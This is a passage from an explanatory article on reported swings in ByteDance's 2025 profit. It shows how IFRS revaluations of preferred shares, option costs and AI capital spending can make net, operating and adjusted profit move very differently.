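# ByteDance's reported 70% fall in 2025 net profit and its spending on AI

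## ByteDance and how its profit is measured

ByteDance is a Beijing-based technology company that owns the short-video apps TikTok and Douyin. In April 2026, Chinese news outlets reported that its net profit had fallen by more than 70% in 2025 because of heavy spending on artificial intelligence. Li Liang, a vice president at Douyin, replied that the fall came mainly from changes in preferred stock and option costs, which have little to do with running the business, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026). In September, 董 reported in *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that net profit had instead risen by 27% in 2025, to $42 billion.

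The reported 70% fall and 27% rise in ByteDance's profit could both be true only if they refer to different measures. "Profit" can mean any of several lines in a company's accounts, and ByteDance doesn't publish accounts that would let outsiders check which line a reporter had heard about.

### What earns and what spends

Two friends, Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo, started ByteDance in a rented Beijing apartment in 2012. Their first hit was Toutiao, a news app. Douyin followed in 2016, and TikTok, its sister app for users outside China, came a year later (Gordon, 2025, *China’s ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S*). All three apps use an algorithm that picks the next item for each user based on what that user has watched or read before. Zhang stepped down as chief executive in 2021 and Liang succeeded him, according to a company profile by Contrary Research. Zhang is still involved,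 though. He recently asked the AI staff to match the leading American laboratories within three years, according to *Στα 400 δισ. δολάρια η αποτίμηση της ByteDance* (Ζαφειροπούλου, 2026), a Greek article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

Douyin is ByteDance's largest source of revenue. 虎嗅网's *字节，已经是最大的互联网公司* (2026), a Chinese commentary, calls advertising, e-commerce and local services, such as restaurant and hotel vouchers, the three pillars of domestic revenue. TikTok earns most of the rest. It sells advertising, takes a commission on the virtual gifts that viewers send to performers, and runs TikTok Shop, which opened in parts of Southeast Asia in 2021 and later spread to the United States and Britain. In January 2026 ByteDance sold 80% of TikTok's US data-security business to a joint venture under American control but kept the app's revenue-generating operations, 董 writes.

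The headline figure for ByteDance's shopping businesses is gross merchandise value (GMV), the total value of the goods merchants sell inside the app. Merchants often sell during live broadcasts, and viewers pay without leaving the app. ByteDance keeps only part of GMV, so GMV can rise sharply while revenue grows much less, and profit less still.

Most of the new spending goes to AI. Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant in China, came out in August 2023 and had 157 million monthly users by late 2025, more than any other AI app in the country. Doubao is also the name of the family of language models behind it. Volcano Engine, the company's cloud business, sells access to those models to other companies. Liang said in September 2026 that ByteDance would put more resources into such corporate customers, according to Yicai's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*.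 Prices are low, with Gordon giving 2.6 yuan, or 37 cents, per million tokens for the basic model. A token is a small unit of the data that a model processes. According to an executive, the daily number of tokens rose from 12.7 trillion in March 2025 to more than 30 trillion in September. Processing each token takes computing power, which comes from the chips and data centres that train and run AI models.

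Douyin and TikTok share recommendation systems, advertising tools and AI models, according to Contrary Research, so the same machines may serve both a chatbot that earns little and an advertising system that earns a great deal. Any figure for ByteDance's "AI spending" therefore depends on how much of the cost of this shared equipment is counted as AI.

### How the figures reach the press

Listed companies must publish audited accounts, with notes that explain what each line contains. ByteDance is unlisted and does not disclose its results, so outsiders rely on leaks.

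Some public information about ByteDance's finances comes from what the company tells its staff. ByteDance pays employees partly in share options, and those granted to new employees take about five years to vest in full, meaning that they belong to the employee. The company occasionally offers to buy vested options back. In October 2026 it offered current and former employees $241.35 a share before tax, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动开启新一轮期权回购* (2026), which reports a letter to all staff. Employees paid this way have good reason to want to know the company's results, and in August 2022 ByteDance sent them a financial report on 2020, 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. The Wall Street Journal saw the report. The resulting story, Fox Business' *TikTok parent ByteDance sees losses swell in push for growth*, remains one of the few accounts of ByteDance's finances to list costs line by line, though the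 report did not separate Douyin's results from TikTok's.

Information about ByteDance also reaches the press through its investors. In 2022, when plans for a share listing had stalled, ByteDance offered its shareholders a way to cash out, and Bloomberg saw the memo, Business Standard reported. The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation* (November 2026), on an offer to buy back up to $6 billion of shares, is based on a letter to shareholders. ByteDance also has a deadline to either go public or let outside shareholders sell their entire stakes back to it, and it has proposed moving that deadline to December 2030, according to The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026). If the investors agree, the company could go several more years without publishing accounts.

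The disputed profit figures come from unnamed sources. Yang's *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges* relies on one person familiar with the matter. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, which 董 summarises, cites three people with knowledge of the results. Three sources are stronger evidence than one, although all three may have seen the same document. A source can also give an accurate number without saying which measure of profit it refers to. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) cited unnamed people who put the 2025 figure at roughly $50 billion, $8 billion more than the later figure. One of the two figures may be wrong, or they may be different measures of profit.

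A few parts of the group file public accounts. British law requires the UK company that manages TikTok's business in Britain, Europe and Latin America to do so, and its 2025 filing shows revenue of $9.1 billion and a first profit, according to 凤凰网's *TikTok欧洲和拉美营收91亿美元，首次盈利* (2026), which cites Forbes. The filing is more reliable than any leak, but it covers a small part of the group, whose total revenue is reported as $186 billion in the same article and about $200 billion in 董's. Third-party compilations need even more care. The Contrary Research profile, for example, puts the value of goods sold on Douyin at about $69 billion for 2024 but more than $374 billion for 2023.

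ByteDance seldom clarifies reports about its finances. Its spokespeople declined to comment on the 2022 financial report and on the 2026 buyback. When Reuters reported in January 2025 that the company had set aside more than $20 billion for capital spending that year, ByteDance called the report "incorrect". Li Liang's reply of April 2026 was unusually forthcoming because it gave a reason for the fall in profit.

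### From revenue to profit

The different meanings of profit are easiest to see in a small company. Suppose a firm runs a video app, and its business is the same two years in a row, with the same customers, staff and bills.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Running costs (marketing, electricity, rented computing power) | −550 | −550 |
| Salaries | −170 | −170 |
| Option cost | −30 | −30 |
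| Depreciation | −50 | −50 |
| **Operating profit** | **200** | **200** |
| Revaluation of preferred shares | 0 | −100 |
| Tax | −40 | −40 |
| **Net profit** | **160** | **60** |
| Add back the revaluation | 0 | +100 |
| Add back the option cost | +30 | +30 |
| **Adjusted profit** | **190** | **190** |

Revenue is what customers pay the firm. Operating profit is revenue minus the cost of running the business, and here it is 200 in both years. Those costs include option cost, which is the expense the firm records for paying staff in share options, and depreciation, which is the year's share of the price of equipment that lasts for several years.

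Net profit is what remains of operating profit after tax and the gains and losses on financial items. In the second year, one financial item causes the entire fall in net profit. The firm once sold investors preferred shares, which carry special rights such as conversion or repayment. International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the rules under which the 70% fall was reportedly calculated, can class such shares as a debt of the company. Their fair value, the estimated price at which they would sell today, has risen by 100, so the firm records a larger debt and a loss, although it has paid out no cash. Net profit drops from 160 to 60, or by more than 60%, and a reporter who saw only that line of the accounts could truthfully write that profit had collapsed.

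To deal with this, the firm reports adjusted profit, which is net profit with chosen items added back, usually the revaluation and the option cost. The result is 190 in both years, which fairly reflects a business that has not changed. But companies decide for themselves which items to add back, so two companies can publish "adjusted" figures that are not comparable.

Of the two usual adjustments, excluding the revaluation of investors' shares is much easier to justify than excluding the cost of options. The revaluation is very weak evidence of how many advertisements the firm sold. Options are pay, and if the firm stopped granting them it would presumably have to raise salaries, which nobody proposes to add back to profit. This point has some force for ByteDance because it spends cash on buying options back and, as Ζαφειροπούλου reports, plans to give its AI staff 300 million shares whose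 value depends on how the AI business performs. A profit figure that excludes share-based pay therefore leaves out some of the cost of AI.

ByteDance's operating and net results have differed widely in the past. In 2021 it made an operating loss of $7.15 billion and a net loss of $84.9 billion, and most of the difference came from changes in the market value of convertible securities, according to the report that employees received. In the first quarter of 2022 it made an operating profit but a net loss of $4.7 billion.

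### Why a server bought for 100 does not cost 100

AI spending appears in these accounts in two different ways. For example, the invented firm has an operating profit of 200 in its first year and could spend another 100 on AI.

If it spends the money on engineers' salaries, the whole 100 counts as a cost of that year and operating profit falls to 100. The same happens if it rents computing power by the month from a cloud provider, because by year-end it has used up what it paid for and has no asset left.

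If the firm instead buys a server for 100 on the first day of the year, the purchase counts as capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and data centres. The firm is no poorer that day, because it has swapped 100 in cash for a machine worth 100. But the machine will wear out or fall behind newer ones, so if the firm expects to use it for five years, it charges a fifth of the price against profit each year. Operating profit in the first year falls by 20, to 180, although the firm has already paid the full 100. If the server had arrived on 1 July, that year's charge would have been only 10.

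The other 80 is deducted from profit over the next four years. Suppose the firm buys one such server every January. Depreciation is 20 in the first year, 40 in the second, then 60 and 80, and in the fifth year it reaches 100, the same as the yearly spending. Until then, profit is higher than it would be if each year's full spending were deducted. If the firm buys more each year than the year before, as companies in an AI race tend to, depreciation stays below spending.

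The yearly cost depends heavily on the estimate that the server will last five years. If the firm spreads the price over three years, the same server costs about 33 a year instead of 20. If it uses five years but finds after two that newer chips have made the server useless, 60 of the original 100 is still on its books, and it must record that 60 as a loss at once. The firm counts the electricity to run the server as a running cost from the day the server is switched on.

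The distinction between the two treatments is not perfectly sharp. Under IFRS, a firm that leases particular machines for several years accounts for them much as if it had bought them. It may also spread the cost of some development work over later years if the work meets certain tests. If the firm borrows 100 to pay for the server, the interest is a cost but the loan itself is not. At 5%, the interest reduces net profit by 5 a year but does not affect operating profit.

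## The first reports: AI spending cut profit by more than 70%

The story broke on Monday, 20 April 2026, apparently with an exclusive in 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site. KrASIA's *ByteDance’s global e-commerce push lifts revenue as AI costs mount* is an edited English version of that article. 36Kr's sources, described only as familiar with the matter, said ByteDance's 2025 net profit fell by more than 70%. They blamed a sharp increase in AI investment in the third and fourth quarters. Revenue still grew, by nearly 50% overseas and roughly 20% domestically. ByteDance had not responded to 36Kr's request for comment by the time of publication.

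By 13:52 that day, the state-owned China Daily had published the same figures in *ByteDance's overseas revenue surges, but profits hit by AI spending* (Li, 2026), attributing them to "domestic media reports".

The reported fall was surprising. In December, Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) had reported net income of about $40 billion for the first nine months of the year. If 36Kr's sources and Bloomberg's were using the same measure of profit, ByteDance must have lost about $30 billion between October and December.

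### Five outlets, possibly one leak

Four more Chinese outlets ran the story that Monday, which makes it look well confirmed. It is less well confirmed than it looks.

Yicai, a Shanghai financial news service, seems the most likely of the outlets to have had its own source. Lv (2026), in *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment*, cited one person familiar with the matter, who attributed the fall in profit to higher spending on computing power, infrastructure and research in the second half of the year. The person also argued that such spending makes sense, and no other outlet had that argument. But much of what Lv attributes to this person is general comment on the AI industry that an analyst could make without seeing ByteDance's accounts.

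There is less evidence that Securities Times, a state-owned financial daily, had a separate source. CnTechPost's *ByteDance 2025 profit plunges over 70% as AI spending surges* relays its report without mentioning an insider, though the Vietnamese site index.vn says both Securities Times and 36Kr cited people familiar with the matter. The report gives the same figures as 36Kr and also places the AI spending in the third and fourth quarters. CnTechPost adds some background on ByteDance's AI push, but nothing further on the 2025 accounts.

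Jiemian may have had its own source, or it may have rewritten 36Kr's story and found someone to confirm it. In Jiemian's English report, Yang relied on one person familiar with the matter. TechNode's *ByteDance 2025 profit drops over 70% amid surging AI investment* (2026) summarises Jiemian's Chinese report and refers to "sources", plural. That summary matches 36Kr's story almost point for point, including the nearly 70% growth in the value of goods sold on TikTok Shop. Yang's report is more specific about where the money went, naming AI chips, model development and computing infrastructure.

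Caixin's *ByteDance’s Profit Plunges 70% on Aggressive AI Spending* (2026), published at 7:22 p.m., has the oddest sourcing. Caixin wrote that ByteDance "disclosed the operational data for 2025 on Monday", but credited the next figures to "sources with knowledge of the matter". Reporters would have had little need for insiders if the company had just published its results. Caixin repeated the word "disclosed" the next day. Yet Lv wrote on the Monday that ByteDance had not officially confirmed the figures, and neither 36Kr nor Jiemian could get a response from the company.

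ByteDance may have given the data to its shareholders or staff, and Caixin called that a disclosure, but Caixin is at least as likely to have used the word loosely. Even read literally, Caixin's report connects the disclosure to revenue growth and does not say that the company announced a 70% fall in profit or blamed AI for it.

The five outlets also agree on all the main figures, apart from small differences in wording such as "nearly". All five, for instance, say the overseas share of revenue rose from 25% to 30% or a little more. If five reporters had seen the accounts separately, at least one would probably have reported something different, such as operating profit, a quarterly result or the profit in yuan, but none did. The simplest explanation is that several newsrooms received the same document or briefing, or that one received it and the others followed. Either way, the five reports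 should count as one or two pieces of evidence.

None of this makes the 70% figure wrong. The best corroboration came from the company's side. Li Liang disputed the cause of the fall but not the figure, which he described as a result under IFRS, according to The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*.

### The insiders' explanation

The insiders' case for AI as the cause is reasonable. If overseas sales made up a quarter of ByteDance's revenue in 2024 and then grew by 50%, while the rest grew by 20%, total revenue rose by about 27%. With a 70% fall in net profit, ByteDance would have kept less than a quarter as much profit from each yuan of sales as it had the year before. Weak sales cannot explain this, so some cost or charge must have grown enormously. The sources pointed to AI, where ByteDance was already known to be spending heavily.

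Their timing is plausible too. They placed the jump in spending in the second half of 2025, and the number of tokens ByteDance's models processed daily more than doubled between March and September. Yang's source said the computing infrastructure was for both training and inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Inference costs grow with use, and the electricity and any rented computing power reduce profit immediately.

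So does the pay of researchers. According to index.vn, ByteDance's recruits include a 17-year veteran of Google and researchers who had worked on DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen, two prominent Chinese models. In the fourth quarter ByteDance also began piloting what CnTechPost calls the "Doubao Long-Term Incentive Plan", which gives staff virtual shares in the model business. ByteDance priced the first grants at $10 a share and the first buyback at $13.08. The cost of this scheme fits both the insiders' explanation and Li Liang's.

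According to 36Kr's sources, ByteDance had recently warned shareholders that its spending on "technical resources" would rise further in 2026. This is probably the strongest part of the account, because a company has good reason to be careful about what it tells its investors. If management expected AI costs to reduce profit in 2026, it is easy to believe that they had already done so in 2025.

Besides AI, KrASIA cites the new data-security joint venture in the United States as a reason to expect thin margins, and Yang mentions extra compliance costs overseas. The warning was also a forecast for 2026, so it cannot establish why profit fell in 2025.

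Both outlets supported the forecast with earlier press reports on capital spending. In Yang's version, more than half of total capital spending would go to AI processors and related infrastructure, while in KrASIA's, more than half of the *increase* would go to computing infrastructure for AI models. If a company raises its capital spending from 100 to 120, half of the total is 60 and half of the increase is 10. Neither outlet attributed its claim to its insiders.

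Spending on chips and data centres also explains the fall in profit less well than spending on salaries and electricity. Index.vn, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026, up from about 85 billion the year before. But depreciation spreads the cost of hardware over several years, so a rush of purchases in the third and fourth quarters would have hurt profit mostly in later years.

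Some of the evidence that reporters presented alongside the fall is from 2026. CnTechPost mentions a drive to recruit more than 7,000 interns, many of them for AI work, and an agreement to sell Moonton, ByteDance's games business, to Saudi Arabia's Savvy Games Group for over $6 billion. Both date from March 2026. They show the company's priorities but don't explain its 2025 profit.

### Computing power as the price of staying in

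Lv's source also defended the spending behind the fall. The source argued that investment in computing power is an important "ticket to the endgame" of AI. On this view, a large technology company has to spend heavily to stay in the contest, and volatile profits are a result. The source said ByteDance had a "computing power deficit" to make up, and connected this with rising computing costs, the difficulty of keeping talented staff and uncertainty about which technical path would win.

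The argument has some force. Training a large model takes many chips running together for a long time, and a company that waits until the technology has settled may find that its rivals already have the chips, engineers and users. But the argument would support almost any level of spending, and Lv's source didn't say how much was needed. It also addresses whether ByteDance was right to spend the money, not whether the spending cut its profit by 70%.

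Lv listed several projects on which ByteDance was reportedly spending:

- **Dayu server cabinets**, which ByteDance designed itself. Each holds between 64 and 128 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the work in training AI models. Liquid carries away their heat, which makes it practical to pack them closely.
- **MegaScale**, a training cluster that can support tens of thousands of GPUs. Its purpose is the stable training of "mixture-of-experts" models with trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. A model of this type uses only some of its parts for each token, which saves computing power.
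- **Optical chips**, which use light where ordinary chips use electrical signals. ByteDance was developing its own.

Lv added that ByteDance was buying computing resources from a wider range of suppliers.

The list makes "AI investment" more concrete, and it suggests that ByteDance was building its own systems as well as buying other companies' chips. It doesn't help much to explain the profit figure, because Lv gave no cost or date for any of the projects, and the list mixes equipment with research, which reduce profit at different speeds.

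### Where the $9 billion came from

The 2025 profit of $9 billion in the April coverage was an estimate, not a leaked figure. Lv took a net profit of $33 billion for 2024, applied the fall of more than 70%, and concluded that ByteDance was "likely to have made about USD9 billion". The South China Morning Post did the same calculation and got around $10 billion, according to index.vn.

A fall of exactly 70% from $33 billion leaves $9.9 billion, so "more than 70%" means a profit below that. The South China Morning Post's figure is this upper limit after rounding. Lv's figure corresponds to a fall of about 73%, but no source had given a percentage that precise. A fall of 79% would fit the reports just as well and would leave about $7 billion. The two estimates are close because they use the same inputs, so they do not confirm each other.

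The $33 billion base is also second-hand. Lv wrote that ByteDance "reported" it, but the South China Morning Post credited the number to The Information. The calculation combines a percentage from one set of anonymous sources with a dollar amount from another. It is valid only if both refer to the same measure of profit, and in April no one had shown that they did. If the 70% described net profit under IFRS and the $33 billion was an adjusted figure, the $9 billion doesn't correspond to any line in ByteDance's accounts. There is good reason to suspect such a mismatch, because The Information's later figure for 2025, which 董 relays, was $42 billion, more than four times either estimate.

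### What the reporters did not have

None of the five outlets explained how the net profit had been calculated. Until Li Liang replied, readers could not have known that the 70% figure came from IFRS accounts, or that revaluations of preferred shares might have contributed to the fall. Operating profit, which excludes those revaluations, would have helped readers judge the insiders' explanation. If it had also fallen by about 70%, that would have strongly supported their account.

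No one reported how much ByteDance had spent on AI in 2025. Yang gave figures only for its competitors: more than $70 billion each for the American technology giants and about $45 billion in capital spending for OpenAI. The insiders claim that extra AI costs were large enough to wipe out most of the profit of a very profitable company, and descriptions of the increases as "sharp" and "significant" are too vague to confirm or refute that.

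The April reports also did not break down the fall in profit, even by half-year, although the explanation depends entirely on what happened after June. According to KrASIA, TikTok made a "substantial profit" in 2025, but 36Kr's sources did not disclose the amount. Readers therefore cannot tell from these reports how much of the fall was in the Chinese business, where much of the AI spending presumably is.

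The story kept spreading despite these gaps. 36Kr had attributed the AI explanation to its sources, but Semafor's *ByteDance profit falls on AI spending* (2026), published that evening in the United States, stated it as fact and treated the fall as a sign of financial strain on Chinese technology companies in general. It did not mention Li Liang's explanation. On 26 April, after Li had replied, Yicai's technology weekly still led with the fall of more than 70%. When ByteDance's profit slipped in the first half of 2026, *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (Lv, 2026) again gave AI investment as the reason, citing only "market news".

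## The company's reply: preferred shares and option costs

Li Liang answered the reports on 20 April, the day they came out, in a post on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. ByteDance did not comment on the figures, according to TechNode, so the post is the closest thing to an official reply. Four days earlier, Li had denied a rumour that Guo Daya, a former DeepSeek researcher, had joined ByteDance's Seed AI team on nearly 100 million yuan ($14.6 million) a year (Yicai Global, 2026). He seems to act as an informal spokesman and probably had the company's approval to discuss its profit, but he was also defending his employer.

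### Four claims and no amounts

The Standard gives the fullest English account of the post, in which Li made four claims:

1. The fall of more than 70% is a figure under IFRS.
2. It reflects movements in preferred stock and option costs, as well as rising investment in new businesses.
3. Without the preferred stock and option items, revenue and profit both grew.
4. The operating margin, which is operating profit as a share of revenue, did fall in the second half of 2025, because Douyin's e-commerce growth slowed and new businesses cost more. But it fell less steeply than reported.

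On the second claim, Caixin reports that Li attributed the fall "mainly" to preferred stock and options, while The Standard reports that he listed both causes without ranking them. Both may be fair paraphrases, but Caixin's leaves much less room for AI spending as a cause. In both versions, Li conceded that new businesses had reduced the operating margin. He didn't single out AI, though it is probably the most expensive of them.

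The part of the third claim about revenue adds nothing new, because preferred shares and options don't affect revenue and 36Kr's sources had already said that it grew. The part about profit matters more but is vague, since "grew" could mean 1% or 40%. The later report of a 27% rise to $42 billion, which 董 relays, fits it well. But that report doesn't state its measure of profit, so it can't show that Li's two items account for the difference between that rise and the reported 70% fall.

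The fourth claim compares two different margins. The April reports described a drop in the *net* margin, but Li replied about the *operating* margin. The April figures imply that the net margin shrank by over three-quarters, so almost any fall in the operating margin would look mild by comparison.

Profit can rise while the margin falls. If a company earns 20 on sales of 100 and its sales grow to 127, roughly the growth that the April figures imply for ByteDance, its profit rises as long as its margin stays above about 16%. So ByteDance's operating margin could have fallen by several percentage points and Li's claim of growth could still be true.

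Li explained which accounting rules the 70% figure came from and did not deny it. ByteDance does sometimes deny reported figures. It denied a report that its 2023 profit had jumped 60% to $40 billion, according to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance denies report of profit surge in 2023*. An executive who knew the 70% figure was invented would have had good reason to say so, so some line in ByteDance's accounts probably did fall by about that much.

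But he did not say how large the preferred stock and option items were, or what profit was without them. Outsiders can check whether the mechanism in his post works as he described and whether it has affected ByteDance before.

Some analysts ignored the distinction. Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, writes that the 70% fall reversed Bloomberg's earlier estimate of about $50 billion in profit for 2025. If Li is right, the fall does not contradict that estimate, because the two figures measure different things.

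### Why a higher valuation becomes a loss

A company never has to repay the money it raises from ordinary shares, but preferred shares often give investors a way to get their money back. Investors in a private company can't sell on a stock exchange, so they negotiate a way out, such as the right to make the company buy back their shares if it hasn't listed by a certain date. The deadline for ByteDance to go public or let its investors sell out appears to be an arrangement of this kind.

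Under IFRS, an instrument is a liability if the company cannot avoid paying out cash on it, even if the contract calls it a share. A conversion right can also make it a liability when the number of ordinary shares the investor will receive isn't fixed in advance. The company then usually values the whole instrument at fair value.

The loss arises in a few steps. The figures here are invented:

1. Investors pay $10 billion for preferred shares that convert into 20% of a company, which values the company at $50 billion. The company records $10 billion in cash and a liability of $10 billion.
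2. A year later the company is worth $80 billion. The investors' 20% is now worth $16 billion.
3. The company raises the liability from $10 billion to $16 billion and charges the extra $6 billion against that year's profit.
4. It pays nobody. The investors are $6 billion richer on paper, and the company's bank balance is the same as before.

As a formula:

**charge = share of the company held as such preferred stock × rise in the company's value**

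Here that is 20% × $30 billion = $6 billion. The formula is approximate because preferred shares carry extra rights, which can make them worth somewhat more than the same fraction of ordinary shares, and because the company may sell or buy back shares during the year. IFRS also excludes from profit the part of the change that comes from a change in the company's own creditworthiness.

When good news about the business raises the company's value, the charge lowers its net profit, which is the opposite of what most people would expect. If the company in the example then fell in value from $80 billion to $60 billion, the liability would shrink to $12 billion and the company would record a gain of $4 billion.

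The multiplier could be large for ByteDance. TikTok has said that global investors own roughly 60% of its parent company, with the founder and employees holding about 20% each. If all of the investors' shares were preferred stock of this type, every $10 billion added to ByteDance's value would reduce its net profit by $6 billion. Some may be ordinary shares, or preferred shares without the rights that create a liability, so 60% is a rough upper limit on the multiplier.

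A large charge in 2025 would not by itself explain a fall in profit. For example, a company that earns 30 every year before revaluation and charges 6 in both years has a net profit of 24 in both. If it instead charges 6 in the first year and 20 in the second, net profit falls from 24 to 10, or by 58%. Li's explanation therefore works only if ByteDance's charges were much bigger in 2025 than in 2024, which depends on how fast its valuation rose in each year.

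### The $84.9 billion loss of 2021

ByteDance's 2021 results show how large these charges can get. The company's net loss that year was bigger than its revenue of $61.7 billion. Fox Business reported that $75.6 billion of the loss, or 89%, came from changes in the market value of "a range of convertible securities." These securities are probably largely the preferred stock that Li was talking about.

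The growth rates in the same article make it possible to work out roughly what happened in 2020 as well:

| $ billion | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operating loss | 2.14 | 7.15 |
| Loss on convertible securities | about 43 | 75.6 |
| Net loss | about 45 | 84.9 |

In both years, the operating loss and the revaluation together made up nearly all of the net loss, leaving at most a couple of billion dollars for tax and everything else.

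In 2022, Fox Business explained an unrealised loss as a drop in the market value of a security before its owner sells it. That describes an investor's loss, but ByteDance had issued the securities and recorded a loss because they had become more valuable. A reader who relied on the explanation would have concluded that ByteDance's value had collapsed, when it had risen sharply.

Pandaily's *ByteDance Did Not Lose $84.9B in 2021 as Claimed* makes the other mistake. It describes the revaluation charge as "decreasing by more than 76%" from 2020, but the charge increased by that much. A 76% decrease would put the 2020 charge at about $315 billion, seven times that year's net loss.

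Pandaily reports that people close to ByteDance confirmed the figures to STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial outlet. It also relays an explanation by LatePost, a Chinese business publication. In LatePost's example, investors buy in when ByteDance is worth $10 billion. When it is worth $50 billion, they have gained $40 billion, so ByteDance records a $40 billion loss. This is the formula above with the investors' share set at 100%. If they held 20%, the loss would be $8 billion.

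With investors holding 60% of ByteDance, the actual charge of $75.6 billion implies that the company's value rose by about $126 billion in 2021, or by more if less of their stake was this type of preferred stock. That increase is huge but plausible for a company that was buying back shares at a $300 billion valuation the following year, according to ETCentric's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Sees Losses Rise but Shows Profit* (2022).

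ByteDance's cash reserves also suggest that it did not spend $84.9 billion more than it took in during 2021. Pandaily puts the reserves at about $34.1 billion at the end of that year. ByteDance would have needed enormous new funding to have that much left after such a shortfall.

This effect weakened in the first quarter of 2022, when ByteDance's net loss was $4.7 billion, down from $29.1 billion a year earlier. Fox Business suggested that ByteDance may have adjusted its valuation after the Chinese government's crackdown on technology companies. If so, much of the apparent improvement came from the crackdown's effect on the valuation. ByteDance also made an operating profit that quarter, so the business itself may have improved too.

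LatePost was right that ByteDance "didn't really lose so much money", as Pandaily puts it. But the 2021 operating loss was real and more than three times the 2020 loss. ByteDance spent $14.6 billion on research and development that year and $19.2 billion on selling and marketing. A huge paper charge can coincide with a real deterioration in a company's business and make it harder to see. So even a complete account of ByteDance's preferred shares in 2025 would not rule out a substantial effect from AI spending.

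### What listing did to Kuaishou's accounts

Pandaily names two Chinese internet companies, Meituan and Kuaishou, whose prospectuses showed net losses of tens of billions of yuan for similar reasons. Kuaishou is the better comparison because it is Douyin's main rival in short video and its public accounts cover periods both with and without preferred shares. It went public in Hong Kong in February 2021.

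Kuaishou's annual results give both an IFRS profit figure and an adjusted one, which leaves out share-based pay, the revaluation of preferred shares, and some gains and losses on investments.

| Billion yuan | Result under IFRS | Adjusted result | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | −116.6 | −7.9 | 109 |
| 2021 | −78.1 | −18.9 | 59 |
| 2022 | −13.7 | −5.8 | 8 |
| 2023 | +6.4 | +10.3 | 4 |

In 2020, as Kuaishou's listing approached and its estimated value rose, revaluing the preferred shares cost it 106.8 billion yuan. In 2021 it cost another 51.3 billion, all from the few weeks before the shares began trading. On listing, the preferred shares converted into ordinary shares, which Kuaishou doesn't have to revalue, so changes in its share price no longer affected its profit in this way.

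Between 2020 and 2021, Kuaishou's loss under IFRS shrank by a third while its adjusted loss more than doubled. A reporter could have used the accounts to write either that Kuaishou was recovering, based on the IFRS figure, or that it was in growing trouble, based on the adjusted one. Li claims the reverse happened at ByteDance, with IFRS profit falling and adjusted profit growing. Kuaishou's results show that the two measures can move in opposite directions at a very similar company.

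When the preferred shares convert at listing, the company moves the liability into shareholders' equity, where it cancels out the accumulated losses, and records no profit. According to LatePost, as relayed by Pandaily, listing will "offset" the earlier losses, but it does so only on the balance sheet.

Kuaishou's outcome also depended on the listing going ahead. If ByteDance reached its deadline without one and its investors chose to sell, it would have to pay them in cash, including the rise in the liability. Even now it pays part of the increase whenever it buys back preferred shares. If it once sold a share for $10 and buys it back for $16, it pays $6 more than it received. Most investors would presumably rather hold shares in a growing company than force it to find hundreds of billions of dollars, so "no cash paid" is a fair description of most of the charge in a normal year. That description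 is less certain to hold for ByteDance than it was for Kuaishou just before its listing.

A gap of 4 billion yuan remained in 2023, almost three years after Kuaishou's preferred shares had gone. Most of it was share-based pay, a recurring expense for companies that pay staff in shares.

### Options settled in shares and options settled in cash

Li's other item, option costs, follows a separate standard, IFRS 2. The treatment depends on what the employee eventually receives.

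If the company will hand over shares, it estimates the award's value on the grant date and spreads that amount over the years the employee must work to earn it. It doesn't change the estimate when the share price moves. If the company will pay cash instead, it owes a debt that grows with the share price and must be revalued at every reporting date until it pays.

Suppose an employee receives an award worth 100 that vests all at once after four years. Its value doubles to 200 during the second year and then stays there.

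| Charge against profit | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Settled in shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Settled in cash | 25 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 200 |

The cash-settled award costs 75 in the second year. By then the employee has earned half of an award now worth 200, or 100, and the company has recorded only 25 of that. The jump in the share price therefore triples the year's cost, although the employee is doing the same job.

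True options are more sensitive than this. The right to buy a share for 100 when it trades at 200 is worth at least 100. If the share rises by 20% to 240, the right is worth at least 140, an increase of 40%.

Vesting in stages also brings the expense forward. Many companies let staff earn a quarter of an award each year, and under IFRS 2 they treat each quarter as a separate grant. An award worth 100 is then expensed at about 52 in the first year, 27 in the second, 15 in the third and 6 in the fourth. A company that hires many people at once, as ByteDance has been doing for AI, records more than half the cost of their first awards within twelve months. According to Li, awards to the Seed team vest over four years.

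It isn't clear whether ByteDance accounts for its staff options as settled in shares or in cash. The options are on unlisted shares, and for most staff the company's occasional buybacks are presumably the main way to turn them into money. If ByteDance treats the options as settled in shares, a buyback counts as a payment to owners, and only the amount paid above fair value is an expense. But where a company can choose between shares and cash and regularly pays cash, IFRS 2 requires the cash treatment. ByteDance and its auditors have to judge whether its buybacks are regular enough for that, and their decision could change its profit by a lot.

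ByteDance raised the price it pays current employees for a share from $200.41 to $229.50 in April 2026 and to $241.35 in September, a total increase of 20%, according to 华尔街见闻's *字节上调期权价格 涨幅约5%* (2026). Under the cash treatment, the increase would add to ByteDance's costs for 2026. It can't have caused the fall in 2025 profit unless ByteDance had already used a higher value in its year-end accounts. ByteDance made the April increase, of 15%, in the same month that newspapers reported the 70% fall, which shows that the company's view of its own worth had not fallen with the reported profit.

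ETCentric writes that in 2022 ByteDance was issuing restricted stock, which staff must earn by staying at the company, to more than 30,000 employees. Citing Reuters, it adds that ByteDance was spending up to $3 billion on buybacks at the time.

#### Doubao shares

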